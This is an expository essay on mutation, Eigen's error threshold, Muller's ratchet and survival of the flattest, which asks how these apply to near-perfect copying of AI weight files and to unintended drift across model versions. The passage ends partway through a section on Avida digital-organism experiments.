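# Near-perfect digital copying: the error threshold, Muller's ratchet and drift in AI lineages

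## Copying, errors and selection: the ideas needed

Evolutionary theory deals with things that leave copies of themselves, and a good part of it concerns copying errors. These errors give natural selection new variants to work on, but they also damage sequences that already worked well. Biologists built the theory for genes, whose copying always produces occasional errors, but very little of the mathematics is specific to genes. It applies equally to files, which computers can copy with almost no errors. This raises the question of what the theory predicts as the error rate falls to zero, and how far that prediction holds for AI systems, which people store and copy as files.

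Influenza A virus is near the low end of the scale of copying accuracy. Its genome has about 13,500 RNA bases, and the enzyme that copies it does no proofreading. Pauly, Procario and Lauring (2017), in *A novel twelve class fluctuation test reveals higher than expected mutation rates*, estimated that each new copy of the genome contains two or three errors on average. A weight file, which stores the numbers that define a trained neural network, is at the high end. A computer copies the file bit for bit, then calculates a checksum (a short value that depends on the whole contents of the file) and compares it with the original's. If one bit has flipped, the two values will almost certainly differ, and the computer can discard the copy and make another.

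### Replicators and error rates

A replicator is anything whose copies can themselves be copied. It need not do the copying itself. A virus relies on the cell it infects, and a weight file relies on a computer and on somebody who wants a second copy. Heredity is the resulting resemblance between original and copy, and it lets a difference last beyond the individual in which it first appeared. A copying error, or mutation, is an unintended difference between a copy and its original that later copies inherit. A scratch on a hard drive's casing doesn't count, because files copied from the drive don't inherit it.

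One round of copying is a generation. Generations measure the length of a chain of copying, regardless of how many copies exist. If a thousand people download a model from the same server, they hold a thousand first-generation copies, and an error in one download doesn't affect the others. If they had instead passed the file from one person to the next, the last copy would be a thousand generations from the original and could contain every uncorrected error made along the way.

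Error rates can be given per site or per genome. The error rate per site, μ, is the probability that one symbol (a base or a bit) is copied wrongly. The error rate per genome, U, is the expected number of errors in a copy of the whole sequence, which is μ times the length L. A genome of 10,000 bases with μ = 0.0001 has U = 1, an average of one error per copy. If errors strike each site independently, the number per copy follows a Poisson distribution, and the share of copies with k errors is e^(−U) U^k / k!. *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* (Lively, 2024) gives this formula for new mutations in offspring. The share of copies with no errors is e^(−U), which is about 37% when U = 1. Another 37% have one error and the remaining 26% have two or more. An enzyme that copies 9,999 bases in 10,000 correctly therefore makes at least one error in about 63% of its copies of this genome.

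For influenza, with U between 2 and 3, the same formula leaves only 5% to 14% of copies without an error. Some RNA viruses copy more accurately. *SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) by the numbers* (2020) cites the one available measurement for a coronavirus of the same type as SARS-CoV-2, about one error per million bases in each round of replication. On a genome of roughly 30,000 bases, that makes U about 0.03, so some 97% of copies are exact. But the same μ would be far too high for a large neural network, because a weight file of 100 billion bits would pick up around 100,000 wrong bits in each copy. The longer the sequence, the lower μ has to be to keep U small, and computer hardware achieves a far lower μ.

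The biological figures are rougher than they look. Pauly and colleagues inserted a gene for a green fluorescent protein into the virus with one base wrong, so that infected cells would glow only if a particular copying error repaired the gene. They made twelve such viruses, one for each way of substituting one base for another, grew each in many parallel cultures, and counted the cultures with no glowing cells. They then used the Poisson formula to calculate the repair rate from the share of cultures with no repaired virus. This gave a μ of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for one strand and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for another. Earlier tests that counted errors per strand copied had found between 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the new values are several times to nearly a hundred times higher.

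*The not-so-infinite malleability of RNA viruses* (2017) explains that the rate at which mutations arise differs from their frequency, because selection and chance both alter how common a mutation is after it has arisen. Researchers who sequence surviving viruses will miss many of the worst errors, because the viruses with those errors left no descendants. The fluorescence test avoids this bias, but it extrapolates to the whole genome from one short stretch of an inserted gene. An older estimate offers some reassurance. Drake (1993), in *Rates of spontaneous mutation among RNA viruses*, estimated about one mutation per genome per replication for a group of RNA viruses that included influenza, which is within a factor of two or three of the test's result. Furuyama, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Enlarging viral mutation estimation*, point out that published rates are usually single numbers,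 rarely with a statement of uncertainty, so "two or three" is best read as "a few".

### Fitness, selection and chance

In this theory, fitness means the rate at which a replicator leaves copies. If people copy one model twice as often as another, the first has twice the fitness, even if it is worse in every other respect.

Some offspring carry mutations, so Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, multiply fitness by the fraction of offspring without mutations and call the product the replacement rate. A type that leaves three offspring per generation, 80% of them exact copies, has a replacement rate of 2.4. A type that leaves fewer offspring but copies itself more accurately can have a higher replacement rate and outcompete it. The error threshold comes from comparing these rates.

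The selection coefficient, s, is the fraction by which a mutation lowers or raises the reproductive rate. With a harmful s of 0.02, a mutant leaves 98 offspring for every 100 left by the unmutated type. If each further mutation does the same proportional damage, as is usually assumed for simplicity, an individual with k mutations has fitness (1 − s)^k relative to an unmutated one. Ten such mutations reduce fitness to about 82%. In formulas about damage, U counts only harmful errors, so it excludes mutations that don't affect reproduction.

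Genetic drift is change in the frequencies of types caused by chance differences in which individuals reproduce. Suppose each individual leaves one surviving offspring on average, again with a Poisson spread. A single new mutant with no effect on fitness then has a 36.8% chance of leaving no surviving offspring. A 2% advantage lowers that chance to 36.1%, and a 2% handicap raises it to 37.5%. At that stage luck matters far more than selection, and most helpful mutations disappear before selection has much effect on them. Once a type has thousands of members, the luck mostly averages out and the 2% difference starts to matter.

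### The two roles of copying errors

Mutations produce most evolutionary novelty, but they are mostly harmful to the organism that has them. Duffy (2018) makes both points in *Why are RNA virus mutation rates so damn high?* and adds that harmful mutations probably always outnumber helpful ones, whether the overall rate is high or low.

The variation is undirected, meaning that it arises regardless of whether it would help. A population of bacteria in a new environment gets errors of all kinds, with no extra supply of the mutations it could use, and selection keeps the few that happen to work. Adaptation in nature is blind in this sense, and it depends on errors to supply variation.

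Mutation also does damage. In influenza, 28% to 31% of random mutations are lethal. Pauly and colleagues calculated that only 34% to 49% of newly copied genomes can replicate, assuming two or three mutations per genome and a 70% chance that each is survivable. Milder errors are in some ways more troublesome, since their carriers survive and pass them on.

Which role dominates depends on how well adapted the population already is. Duffy describes this with a landscape in which height stands for fitness and mutations are random steps. Low on a slope, a fair share of steps lead upward, but near the summit few do. At the summit, every step that changes fitness leads down, so the best mutation rate is zero if the landscape stays still. An organism in a changing environment can never settle on such a summit, so some errors are useful.

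The high error rates of RNA viruses look at least partly like a side effect of selection for fast copying, and the evidence that they evolved because variation is good for the viruses is weaker than it once seemed. Some of that evidence came from a poliovirus mutant that copies its genome more accurately than the ordinary virus and is less fit in cell culture and in mice. Many virologists attributed its lower fitness to its low diversity. Duffy reports an experiment by Fitzsimmons and colleagues in which a second mutation restored the mutant's copying speed without reducing its accuracy, and its fitness rose. The accurate virus also gained as much fitness as the ordinary one over repeated rounds of growth in cell culture. Slow copying therefore seems to have caused most of the mutant's handicap. The accurate mutant still made many errors, so the experiment compares a high error rate with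 a somewhat lower one and can't show what would happen with no errors.

That leaves two questions about exact copying:

1. If replicators copy themselves without error, does undirected adaptation stop?
2. Does inherited damage stop accumulating?

Both answers seem to be yes, because miscopying produces both the variation and the damage. The first answer depends on what variety the population already contains and whether anything besides miscopying can add to it. The second depends largely on whether a lineage can deteriorate for reasons unrelated to copying.

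### Drift, and the difference between a copy and a successor

People who write about AI often use "drift" for something quite different from genetic drift. They mean that a system has gradually changed in ways nobody intended. Lineage drift is the name used here for cumulative unintended change in an AI system across successive versions, whatever the cause. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot four times to make it better at programming, and each version comes out a little more flattering than the one before. That is lineage drift. Chance in which individuals reproduce has no part in it, and there may be only one individual at a time. (Virologists have a third usage. "Antigenic drift", as *Genome characterization and mutation analysis of human influenza A virus in Thailand* (2022) defines it, is the build-up of point mutations that change influenza's surface proteins and let it evade the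 immune system.)

Genetic drift can eliminate a version even when every copy is perfect. For example, a disk might hold ten files, five of version A and five of version B. In each round, a program fills a new disk with ten perfect copies, each made from a file picked at random from all ten on the old disk. Eventually every file will be version A or every file will be version B.

In the chatbot example, the word "copy" also tends to blur the difference between duplicating a weight file and training a successor model. Duplicating the file reproduces its numbers, whereas training is meant to produce different ones. The developer may adjust the old weights on new data, or train a new network from scratch, partly on the old one's outputs. Either way, the successor can differ from its predecessor in nearly every stored number without any copying error. The quantity μ has no useful meaning for training,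 because it does not attempt to reproduce the original sequence.

Biologists would call the differences between parent and offspring "variation". Most of the variation in a successor model is directed variation, which is heritable change that a person, a training process or an AI system makes to improve something. Directed changes can have undirected side effects, such as the flattery in the example. So a model line may drift even if all the developer's files are bit-perfect. A checksum can confirm that version 4 reached the customer intact, but not that it kept what was good about version 3.

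### Where the ideas came from

In 1937, before the structure of DNA was known, J. B. S. Haldane worked out how much fitness a very large population loses to recurring harmful mutations. Geneticists now call this loss the mutational load, after a 1950 article by Hermann Muller. Haldane found that it depends on how often harmful mutations arise and hardly at all on how harmful each one is, because a milder mutation does less damage to each carrier but persists longer and affects more of them. His argument assumed a population so large that chance doesn't matter. Muller dropped that assumption, and in a 1964 paper quoted by Lively he wrote that "an asexual population incorporates a kind of ratchet mechanism". The individuals with the fewest mutations can die out by bad luck, and without recombination (the mixing of genes from different individuals) the population has almost no way to get them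 back. Felsenstein (1974) named this "Muller's ratchet" in *The Evolutionary Advantage of Recombination*. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen studied long genomes in which every site can mutate. According to Bull and colleagues, he found that the best sequence may be rare even in a population at equilibrium, surrounded by its own mutants, and that at a certain error rate a tiny further increase means selection can no longer maintain it.

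## The error threshold: how much information copying can preserve

Eigen was interested in the origin of life and wanted to know how much information a molecule could hold if it was copied with errors. The maximum sequence length he found depends mostly on the error rate per site, and much more weakly on how much faster the best sequence replicates than its mutants.

### Eigen's equation

Imagine a very large population of sequences, all of length L, in a tank that holds a constant number of them. Sequence i makes up a share x_i of the population and replicates at rate A_i. Its share grows because it produces exact copies of itself, and because errors in copying other sequences occasionally produce it too. Its share shrinks because new copies of everything displace old ones. In symbols:

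dx_i/dt = Σ_j A_j Q_ij x_j − E x_i

Q_ij is the probability that copying sequence j produces sequence i, and E is the population's average replication rate, Σ_j A_j x_j. If the two sequences are bit strings that differ at d positions, copying must flip those d bits and preserve the other L − d, so Q_ij = μ^d (1 − μ)^(L−d).

There is one such equation for every possible sequence, or about 10^15 equations for 50 bits. In the long run, the population settles into a stable mixture of related sequences that keep mutating into one another, called the quasispecies. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) showed that the standard equations for mutation and selection in asexual populations are special cases of Eigen's, although some virologists had treated quasispecies theory as a rival to ordinary population genetics. Eigen's equations assume that each sequence's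 replication rate stays the same however common the sequence becomes, which would be false for a model file that people download because others already use it.

### The two-class case

Most work on the threshold uses a drastic simplification, the single-peak landscape. One "master" sequence replicates at rate σ and all other sequences replicate at rate 1. Let x be the master's share of the population. Its steady value follows in four steps:

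1. In one generation the master produces σx copies and the other sequences produce 1 − x, so the total is 1 + (σ − 1)x.
2. A fraction Q = (1 − μ)^L of the master's copies are exact, so σQx of the new copies are masters. Mutants almost never turn back into the master when sequences are long, because the errors would have to hit exactly the right sites and no others. The model ignores this back mutation.
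3. The master's new share is therefore σQx / (1 + (σ − 1)x).
4. In a steady state the new share equals the old one. Setting them equal and solving gives x = (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1).

The share is positive only if σQ is greater than 1. This is a comparison of replacement rates: the master's is σQ, while that of the mutants as a group is 1, because a miscopied mutant is still a mutant. For small μ, Q is approximately e^(−μL), and the condition becomes

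L < ln σ / μ

or, in terms of errors per genome, U < ln σ.

Suppose the master replicates ten times as fast as its mutants and the copier gets one site in 10,000 wrong. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the maximum length is about 23,000 sites. The master makes up 89% of the population if it has 1,000 sites, 30% at 10,000 and 4% at 20,000, and it disappears at 24,000.

The number of sites a master can have depends far more on copying accuracy than on its superiority. A master that replicated 100 times as fast as its mutants could have 46,000 sites, only twice as many, whereas a tenfold cut in μ would allow 230,000. With an advantage of just 1%, it could have only about 100 sites at the original error rate. Influenza, with two or three errors per copy, would need a σ of roughly 7 to 20 to satisfy the condition. This requirement is probably too strict, because the model counts every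 error as a loss of the master, including errors that don't affect the virus.

The master's share declines gradually, so "threshold" is a slightly misleading word. Bull and colleagues compare the decline to a journey from mountains down to plains. When sequences are long, the make-up of the population changes more abruptly, from close relatives of the master below the threshold to members that wander over the whole range of possible sequences above it. Bull and colleagues also show that the master never vanishes completely if there is any back mutation, but this soon stops mattering as back mutation becomes rarer.

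### The limit of perfect copying

If every copy is exact, Q = 1 and the formula gives x = (σ − 1)/(σ − 1) = 1. The whole population consists of the master, and the mutant cloud disappears. The maximum length, ln σ / μ, goes to infinity as μ goes to zero, even if σ is only slightly above 1. In the full equation, every term that turned one sequence into another drops out, which leaves

dx_i/dt = (A_i − E) x_i

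Each sequence now spreads if it replicates faster than the average and declines if it replicates more slowly. With two types, the faster one grows along an S-shaped logistic curve, as Wilke points out, and takes over completely, whatever flaws it has.

The error threshold puts no limit on the length of a perfectly copied sequence. But even a very small error rate μ limits the length L, because the threshold condition depends on μ times L. If a file grows a thousandfold, μ has to fall a thousandfold to keep it equally far from the threshold.

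The limit assumes that the master exists. With any positive error rate, the full equation leads to the same final mixture from any starting population, though it may take an astronomically long time. At μ = 0, the outcome depends on the starting population, because a sequence that is absent at the start stays absent. The fastest-copying sequence among those present then takes over. The equation also assumes an infinite population. In a finite one, chance can eliminate the best type even when the error rate is below the threshold.

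### Eigen's paradox

The length limit creates a puzzle about the origin of life. Modern cells copy their genes accurately because they have enzymes that do the copying and correct mistakes, but the genes for those enzymes take up space in the genome. In *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) describe the resulting problem, called Eigen's paradox. Before life began, copying errors would have kept the first replicating molecules too short to encode what they needed to copy themselves more accurately.

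Suppose, for illustration, that copying without enzymes gets one base in 100 wrong and that σ is 10. The maximum length is then about 230 bases. Each amino acid takes three bases to specify, so the molecule could encode a protein of at most 76 amino acids, even if it encoded nothing else. If a useful copying enzyme has to be several times that size, the molecule can't reach the necessary length by small extensions, because errors would destroy each extension before the enzyme was complete. Researchers are still discussing how early evolution avoided this problem, according to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* (Drossel, 2018).

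A weight file doesn't face this paradox, because it doesn't encode the machinery that copies it. Engineers design the disks, memory chips and checksum software separately. An error in the file may ruin the model, but it won't make the next copy less accurate, and the file doesn't have to get longer for copying to improve. Influenza's genome, by contrast, includes the genes for its own copying enzyme, so a mutation can make later copying less accurate, and better copying may require a longer genome.

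Copying software is itself a file, and a damaged version could damage other files. But engineers can replace it with a sound version from another machine, which a population of early molecules could not do. Escaping the paradox depends on this separation between the copier and what it copies.

### How much depends on the landscape

The single-peak landscape is unrealistic because it gives a sequence with one error the same fitness as a sequence with a thousand. Drossel works through several alternatives, some of which have no error threshold.

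Some fitness landscapes have no error threshold. If every additional error lowers fitness by the same proportion, selection works against further errors however many the population already has, and a rising error rate moves the population gradually away from the best sequence. If any sequence with more than a fixed number of errors dies, all living members stay near the best sequence. If fitness values are scattered at random between fixed limits, nearly optimal sequences turn up everywhere, and the population doesn't cluster around one of them even at low error rates. A threshold reappears if fitness falls with each error up to a certain number and then stays flat, because a population that accumulates that many errors spreads out.

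Some of the disagreement about thresholds is over definitions. Tejero and colleagues note that researchers have defined the error catastrophe as the loss of the master sequence, as the spread of the population over all sequences, or as a move to sequences that tolerate errors better. The loss and the spread happen at the same error rate on the single-peak landscape, but not necessarily on others.

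### Loss of the master and extinction

Eigen's model holds population size constant, so when the population crosses the error threshold, the master sequence disappears but its mutants remain. Extinction depends on absolute reproduction, so it happens when even the type with the highest replacement rate can't replace itself.

In an example from Bull and colleagues, type A leaves three offspring and type B leaves two, but errors hit A's offspring twice as often. An error turns an offspring of A into B but kills an offspring of B. If errors hit a fraction m of B's offspring, A's replacement rate is 3(1 − 2m) and B's is 2(1 − m). The rates are equal at m = 0.25, where each type replaces itself 1.5 times over. Above that value B displaces A, but the population survives until m reaches 0.5. If A's mutants had all died instead of becoming B, the population would have gone extinct at m = 1/3. Losing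 the master type to hardier mutants can therefore postpone extinction. For this reason, Wilke and Bull and colleagues object to saying that antiviral drugs that raise mutation rates work by pushing viruses over the error threshold, since eliminating a virus means driving it extinct, which is different from crossing the threshold.

The two events are easy to confuse because the same inequality can describe both. Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024), in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*, derive L < ln σ / μ for organisms that each leave σ offspring and die, where a single error kills an offspring. No mutants survive to take over, so a population beyond the limit goes extinct. They simulated populations of 1,000 organisms with σ = 2 and μ = 0.01, which puts the limit at 69.3 sites. The population with 69 sites declined slowly although it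 was under this limit, probably because ln σ / μ is an approximation and the exact condition, σ(1 − μ)^L > 1, puts the limit just below 69.

### The dispute over lethal mutants

The single-peak landscape also contains no lethal mutants. Every mutant replicates at the same rate, however damaged it is, so the mutants can displace the master by outnumbering it. Wilke argued in 2005 that this was the only reason for the threshold. If many mutants can't replicate, they can't compete, and a few masters will always remain in an infinite population of constant size. He relied on a proof by Wagner and Krall that a threshold exists only if there are no lethal genotypes. Viruses have many lethal mutants, so on this view they have no error threshold.

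Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, found a counterexample to the conclusion of Wagner and Krall, who had arranged genotypes in a single chain and allowed each to mutate only into its neighbour. Real sequences can pick up several errors in one copy. A mutant with one wrong site can therefore have that site repaired and another broken at the same time, which still leaves it with one wrong site. The master cannot remain a master in this way, because any error makes it a mutant. Mutants as a class thus lose less to miscopying than the master does, which gives them an advantage when errors are frequent.

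Takeuchi and Hogeweg tested a sequence of 50 bits in which each error reduced fitness by 1%. Without lethal mutants, this landscape has no threshold, as Drossel's analysis also shows. When they made 95% of the mutants lethal, scattered evenly among the possible sequences, a sharp threshold appeared. A simulated finite population of about 100,000 also had a threshold, at a somewhat lower error rate. At a μ of 0.025, its line of common ancestors switched at random between sequences near the best one and almost random sequences.

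In a response printed with the paper, Wilke accepted the counterexample and agreed that the proof doesn't extend beyond a one-dimensional chain. He still maintained that the existence and position of a threshold depend on the landscape, and that crossing it is not extinction. Both claims seem right, and Takeuchi and Hogeweg's own results support the first. But his unqualified statement that lethal mutants rule out a threshold was wrong.

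Both the number and the arrangement of lethal mutations matter. If errors are always lethal at certain sites and never lethal elsewhere, one can leave those sites out of the calculation and treat the rest as a landscape with no lethal mutants. Takeuchi and Hogeweg obtained their threshold by scattering the lethal mutations.

Copying errors can also destroy information without a threshold. On the landscape without lethal mutants, the population still gradually ended up among nearly random sequences, at error rates far below those of completely random copying. The dispute doesn't affect exact copying, because at μ = 0 no type loses copies to error and the fastest type present wins on any fixed landscape.

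### Survival of the flattest

If mutants can beat a faster master because they lose less to errors, the same should be true of two unrelated types. Almost any error might cripple a fast replicator, while most errors barely affect a slower one. When errors are common, most of the fast type's descendants are damaged but most of the slow type's are fine, so the slow type can win. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because on a fitness landscape the slow type sits on a low, flat peak and the fast type on a tall, narrow one.

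Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues tested the idea in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001). Their digital organisms were short programs that copied themselves while the system introduced random errors. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-rate population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, and the slower program won in every pair once the mutation rate was high enough.

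Comas and colleagues later repeated the competition with populations of different sizes, and Wilke discusses their results in his 2005 review. Population size had little effect on the mutation rate at which the flatter type began to win, and that type still won consistently in populations of only 250. This matters because critics had argued that Eigen's equations apply only to a population large enough to contain every possible sequence. The shortest programs had 54 instructions, each chosen from a set of 28, so about 10^78 programs were possible, far more than any population could contain. The evidence from living things was weaker, as Wilke knew of no experiment by 2005 that had unequivocally shown such an effect in an RNA virus.

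The effect needs a high error rate. If the fast type replicates r times as fast as the slow one, the worst case for it is that every error ruins it and no error harms the slow type. The fast type then produces exact copies at a relative rate of r e^(−U), against 1 for the slow type, so the slow type can win only if U is greater than ln r. For r = 1.5, that means more than 0.4 errors per copy, whatever the shape of the landscape. At one error per million copies, flatness could make up for a speed difference of at most about one part in a million. With exact copying, it can't make up for any difference, and selection stops favouring sequences for tolerating copying errors.

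Tejero and colleagues argue that the error catastrophe is itself a case of survival of the flattest. In the two-class model, they calculate the selective advantage of the mutants, as a group, over the master. It is negative below the threshold, zero at it and positive above it. In one of their examples, the master replicates at rate 10, the mutants replicate at rate 2, and the sequences have 20 sites. The mutants gain the advantage once the error rate per site passes about 7.7%, because the master then makes exact copies at a rate below 2. On this account, selection continues above the threshold but favours the mutants, so it is wrong to say that mutation overpowers selection at the threshold.

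### A test on evolving programs

The formula for the threshold includes nothing specific to chemistry, so it should apply to programs as well as to molecules. Musso and Feverati (2011), in *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, tested the formula on populations of Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. In this version, each instruction has three entries: what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next.

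Each population had 300 machines and ran for 50,000 generations. The target was a tape holding the binary digits of the fractional part of π. A machine gained one point for every 1 it wrote in the right place and lost three for every 1 in the wrong place. The maximum score was 125. In each generation the simulation sometimes added unused states to a machine, changed each entry with probability μ, and then paired the machines at random. It copied the higher-scoring machine of each pair twice and discarded the other, or copied each once if they tied.

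A machine that is better than all the others therefore doubles in number each generation, apart from copying errors, so σ = 2. The best machines persist only if more than half of their copies work as well as the original. Errors in instructions that a machine never executes do no harm, so only the instructions it executes count towards L. With three entries per instruction, the maximum number of executed instructions is about ln 2 / (3μ), which is about 635 at μ = 0.000364 and 31 at the highest rate tested, 0.00735.

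Across 3,740 runs with different settings, the best machines rarely exceeded the limit. When error rates were high and the simulation added states quickly, populations reached the limit early and then stalled. Better machines kept appearing but soon died out. No machine made efficient use of the instructions the limit allowed. A machine with 300 instructions could in principle write any tape perfectly, but the highest score in any run was 70, and machines that scored 47 used anywhere from 131 to 443 instructions.

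Musso and Feverati conclude that evolution pushes such populations towards the threshold. Machines tended to improve by bringing more instructions into use, and each new instruction was another place where a copying error could do harm. This continues until the losses from failed copies outweigh the gains from better performance. Musso and Feverati assume that improvements remain possible, that better performers are harder to copy intact, and that no machine copies perfectly. The observed limit is a good check on the mathematics but a weaker check on whether the formula holds in nature, because the authors derived it from the same artificial selection rule that they simulated.

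The highest average scores came at the intermediate error rate of 0.000364. At higher rates the threshold limited the machines, and at lower rates there was too little variation for selection to work on. With no errors, the formula would allow an unlimited number of instructions, but the machines would never have used them, because the added states had no effect until a mutation brought them into use. Every machine would have kept writing the same tape it wrote in the first generation.

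## Decay below the threshold: mutation–selection balance and Muller's ratchet

A population below the error threshold keeps its best sequence, but most of its members may still carry harmful mutations, because copying adds new ones every generation and selection takes time to remove them. In a very large population, the two processes reach mutation–selection balance, where the amount of damage stays constant. In a smaller population, chance can wipe out the undamaged members, and then the damage grows.

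### The load at balance

John Haigh published the standard model of Muller's ratchet in 1978. In *How often does the ratchet click?* (2007), Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger set out his model for a population of N members that reproduces without recombination. Each member of the next generation has one parent, chosen with probability proportional to (1 − s)^k, where k is the number of harmful mutations the parent carries. The offspring inherits all its parent's mutations and gains a Poisson-distributed number of new ones, U on average. Mutations never reverse.

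If N is so large that chance doesn't matter, the average fitness takes only a line of algebra. Let x be the share of members with no mutations, and let W be the population's average fitness, on a scale where an unmutated member has fitness 1. Unmutated members reproduce 1/W times as fast as the average, and a fraction e^(−U) of their offspring are free of new mutations, so their share in the next generation is x e^(−U)/W. In a steady state this must equal x, which gives

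W = e^(−U)

as long as some unmutated members exist. The missing fitness, 1 − e^(−U), is the mutational load. It is about 9.5% at U = 0.1 and 63% at U = 1. Wilke points out that this result, the Haldane–Muller principle, holds approximately in many cases but not all. If some mutations are neutral, for example, a population can gather among sequences that errors are less likely to harm, and its load is then smaller.

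The selection coefficient s has dropped out, as Haldane found, because less harmful mutations accumulate in greater numbers. Suppose the number of mutations per member follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. Selection favours members with fewer mutations, which lowers the mean among parents to m(1 − s), and copying then adds U. The two effects cancel when m = U/s. At U = 0.1, the average member therefore has ten mutations if each costs 1% of fitness, but only one if each costs 10%, so both populations lose about the same amount of fitness.

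The mutation-free share of a population is e^(−U/s). With U = 0.1, that is 37% when each mutation reduces fitness by 10% and 0.0045% when each reduces it by 1%. In an infinite population, either share contains infinitely many members, but in a finite one, 0.0045% may be only a few individuals.

### How a click happens

The members with the fewest mutations form the best class, which has about N·e^(−U/s) members. With N = 100,000 and s = 0.01, that is about 4.5 members at U = 0.1 and about 99,990 at U = 0.000001. At the higher error rate, the ratchet works like this:

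1. Each of the four or five unmutated members leaves, on average, one unmutated offspring, because its above-average fitness exactly makes up for the offspring that copying errors spoil. The actual number varies by chance.
2. When the class is at its usual size, there is about a 1% chance per generation that it leaves no unmutated offspring at all. If bad luck has already reduced it to two members, the chance is about 14%.
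3. Once that happens, everyone in the population has at least one mutation, and so will all their descendants. This is a click of the ratchet.
4. The members with one mutation are now the best class. There were about 45 of them, but mutants from the old best class had been topping up their numbers, and that supply has ended. They dwindle towards 4.5 members, while the average fitness of the population falls by 1%.
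5. The new best class is then as vulnerable as the old one was.

In step 4, the new best class takes (1/s)·ln(U/s) generations to shrink to about 1.6 times its final size, according to Haigh's estimate, which Etheridge and colleagues reproduce. In this example, that is 230 generations.

Back mutation or recombination could reverse a click. A back mutation would repair the damaged site, but *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* ignores this possibility for very long genomes, as the two-class model does. Recombination is a far better remedy. If one genome has a mutation near its beginning and another has one near its end, an offspring that takes the end of the first and the beginning of the second has neither mutation. Two copies of a file damaged in different places could be combined in the same way.

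### How often the ratchet clicks

Selection partly protects the best class. If the class shrinks, the population's average fitness falls, which gives the remaining best members a bigger advantage over the others. Neher and Shraiman (2012), in *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet*, showed that this correction is delayed by roughly 1/s generations, because most of the population descends from best-class members of many generations ago. During the delay, the class is exposed to further chance losses, so the ratchet runs faster than it would if selection responded at once.

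The click rate depends mainly on n·s, where n is the size of the best class. According to *Clonal interference and Muller's ratchet in spatial habitats* (2013), fitness declines continuously when n·s is below 1, and clicks become exponentially rare when it is well above 1. In the example with 4.5 members, n·s is 0.045. When n·s is large, *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet* (2011) approximates the average survival time of the best class as n·√π·(ns)^(−3/2)·e^(ns). With s = 0.01, a class of 1,000 would last about 1.2 million generations on average, and a class of 2,000 about 19 billion.

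These figures are rough. Neher and Shraiman found that the effective strength of selection on the best class varies with U/s, whereas earlier formulas treated it as a constant, and a modest error in an exponent has a large effect on the result. Etheridge and colleagues remark that even the simplest models have no closed formula for the click rate. *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* (2026) mentions a recent calculation of the rate for one variant of the model, but it covers only part of that variant's range.

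Etheridge and colleagues offer a rule of thumb, supported by their simulations, based on γ = U/(s·ln(NU)). When γ is between 0.5 and 1, the time between clicks is roughly proportional to n, and when γ is below 0.5, the time becomes exponentially long. For N = 100,000 and s = 0.01, γ crosses 0.5 between U = 0.04 and U = 0.05, so a slight improvement in copying accuracy can nearly stop the ratchet.

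The same sensitivity makes it hard to tell whether the ratchet is running in a natural population. If s were 0.02 instead of 0.01 in the example with U = 0.1, the best class would have 674 members instead of 4.5. If s were 0.005, the expected number would be 0.0002, so no such class would exist. *Loss of least-loaded class in asexual populations due to drift and epistasis* (2008) concludes that knowing whether the ratchet is operating may require very precise estimates of U and s, but biologists rarely have them.

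Haigh's model is also pessimistic because every mutation in it is harmful. Drossel notes that in a genome of finite length, back mutations become more frequent as damage builds up, because there are more damaged sites to reverse, and can eventually stop the ratchet. Some new mutations are also beneficial. She concludes that populations of reasonable size should not accumulate harmful mutations, though the ratchet may matter in particular situations. Neher and Shraiman mention two standard candidates: the degeneration of Y chromosomes, which mostly don't recombine, and the absence of long-lived asexual lineages.

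### How the ratchet differs from the error threshold

A population can lose its best sequence, called the master sequence, through the ratchet or by crossing the error threshold. Loss at the threshold is deterministic, so even an infinite population loses the master sequence when the mutation rate is too high. The ratchet depends on chance and, as Wilke points out, disappears when the population is infinite. According to Bull and colleagues, selection opposes the loss of the master sequence below the threshold and favours its loss above it.

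Staying below the error threshold does not protect a population from the ratchet. Haigh's model has no error threshold, because each further mutation reduces fitness by the same proportion, yet the ratchet can click in any finite population. A larger population greatly slows the ratchet but hardly changes the threshold.

That last statement needs a qualification for very small populations. The survival-of-the-flattest experiments of Comas and colleagues, which found little effect of population size, did not test populations smaller than 250. In *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* (2013), Aston, Channon and colleagues simulated smaller ones. They used sequences of 30 characters and a landscape with a narrow peak of height 15 and a broad peak of height 10. They placed half of each population on each peak and ran 2,000 simulations of up to 10,000 generations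 for every combination of population size and error rate. Small populations lost the narrow peak at much lower error rates than large ones, and the effect was strongest in populations of 100 or fewer.

Their test counted an error rate as critical if 95% of the runs had lost the peak by the end. The test doesn't distinguish peaks lost by chance from peaks that selection could not have maintained in a population of any size. Chance loss, the same process that drives the ratchet, probably accounts for a good part of the difference. (Their sequences recombined, so this was not a test of the ratchet itself.) For a small population the distinction may not matter much in practice, since the best sequence disappears either way.

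### Experiments on small digital populations

Avida is a software system in which short programs copy themselves, with random errors, and compete for memory and processor time. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) used it to run populations of 10 to 10,000 programs for 250,000 generations, with 100 populations of each size. The ancestor had 15 instructions, and each copied instruction had a 1% chance of error. The ancestor therefore averaged 0.15 such errors per copy, including harmless ones, and longer programs averaged more.

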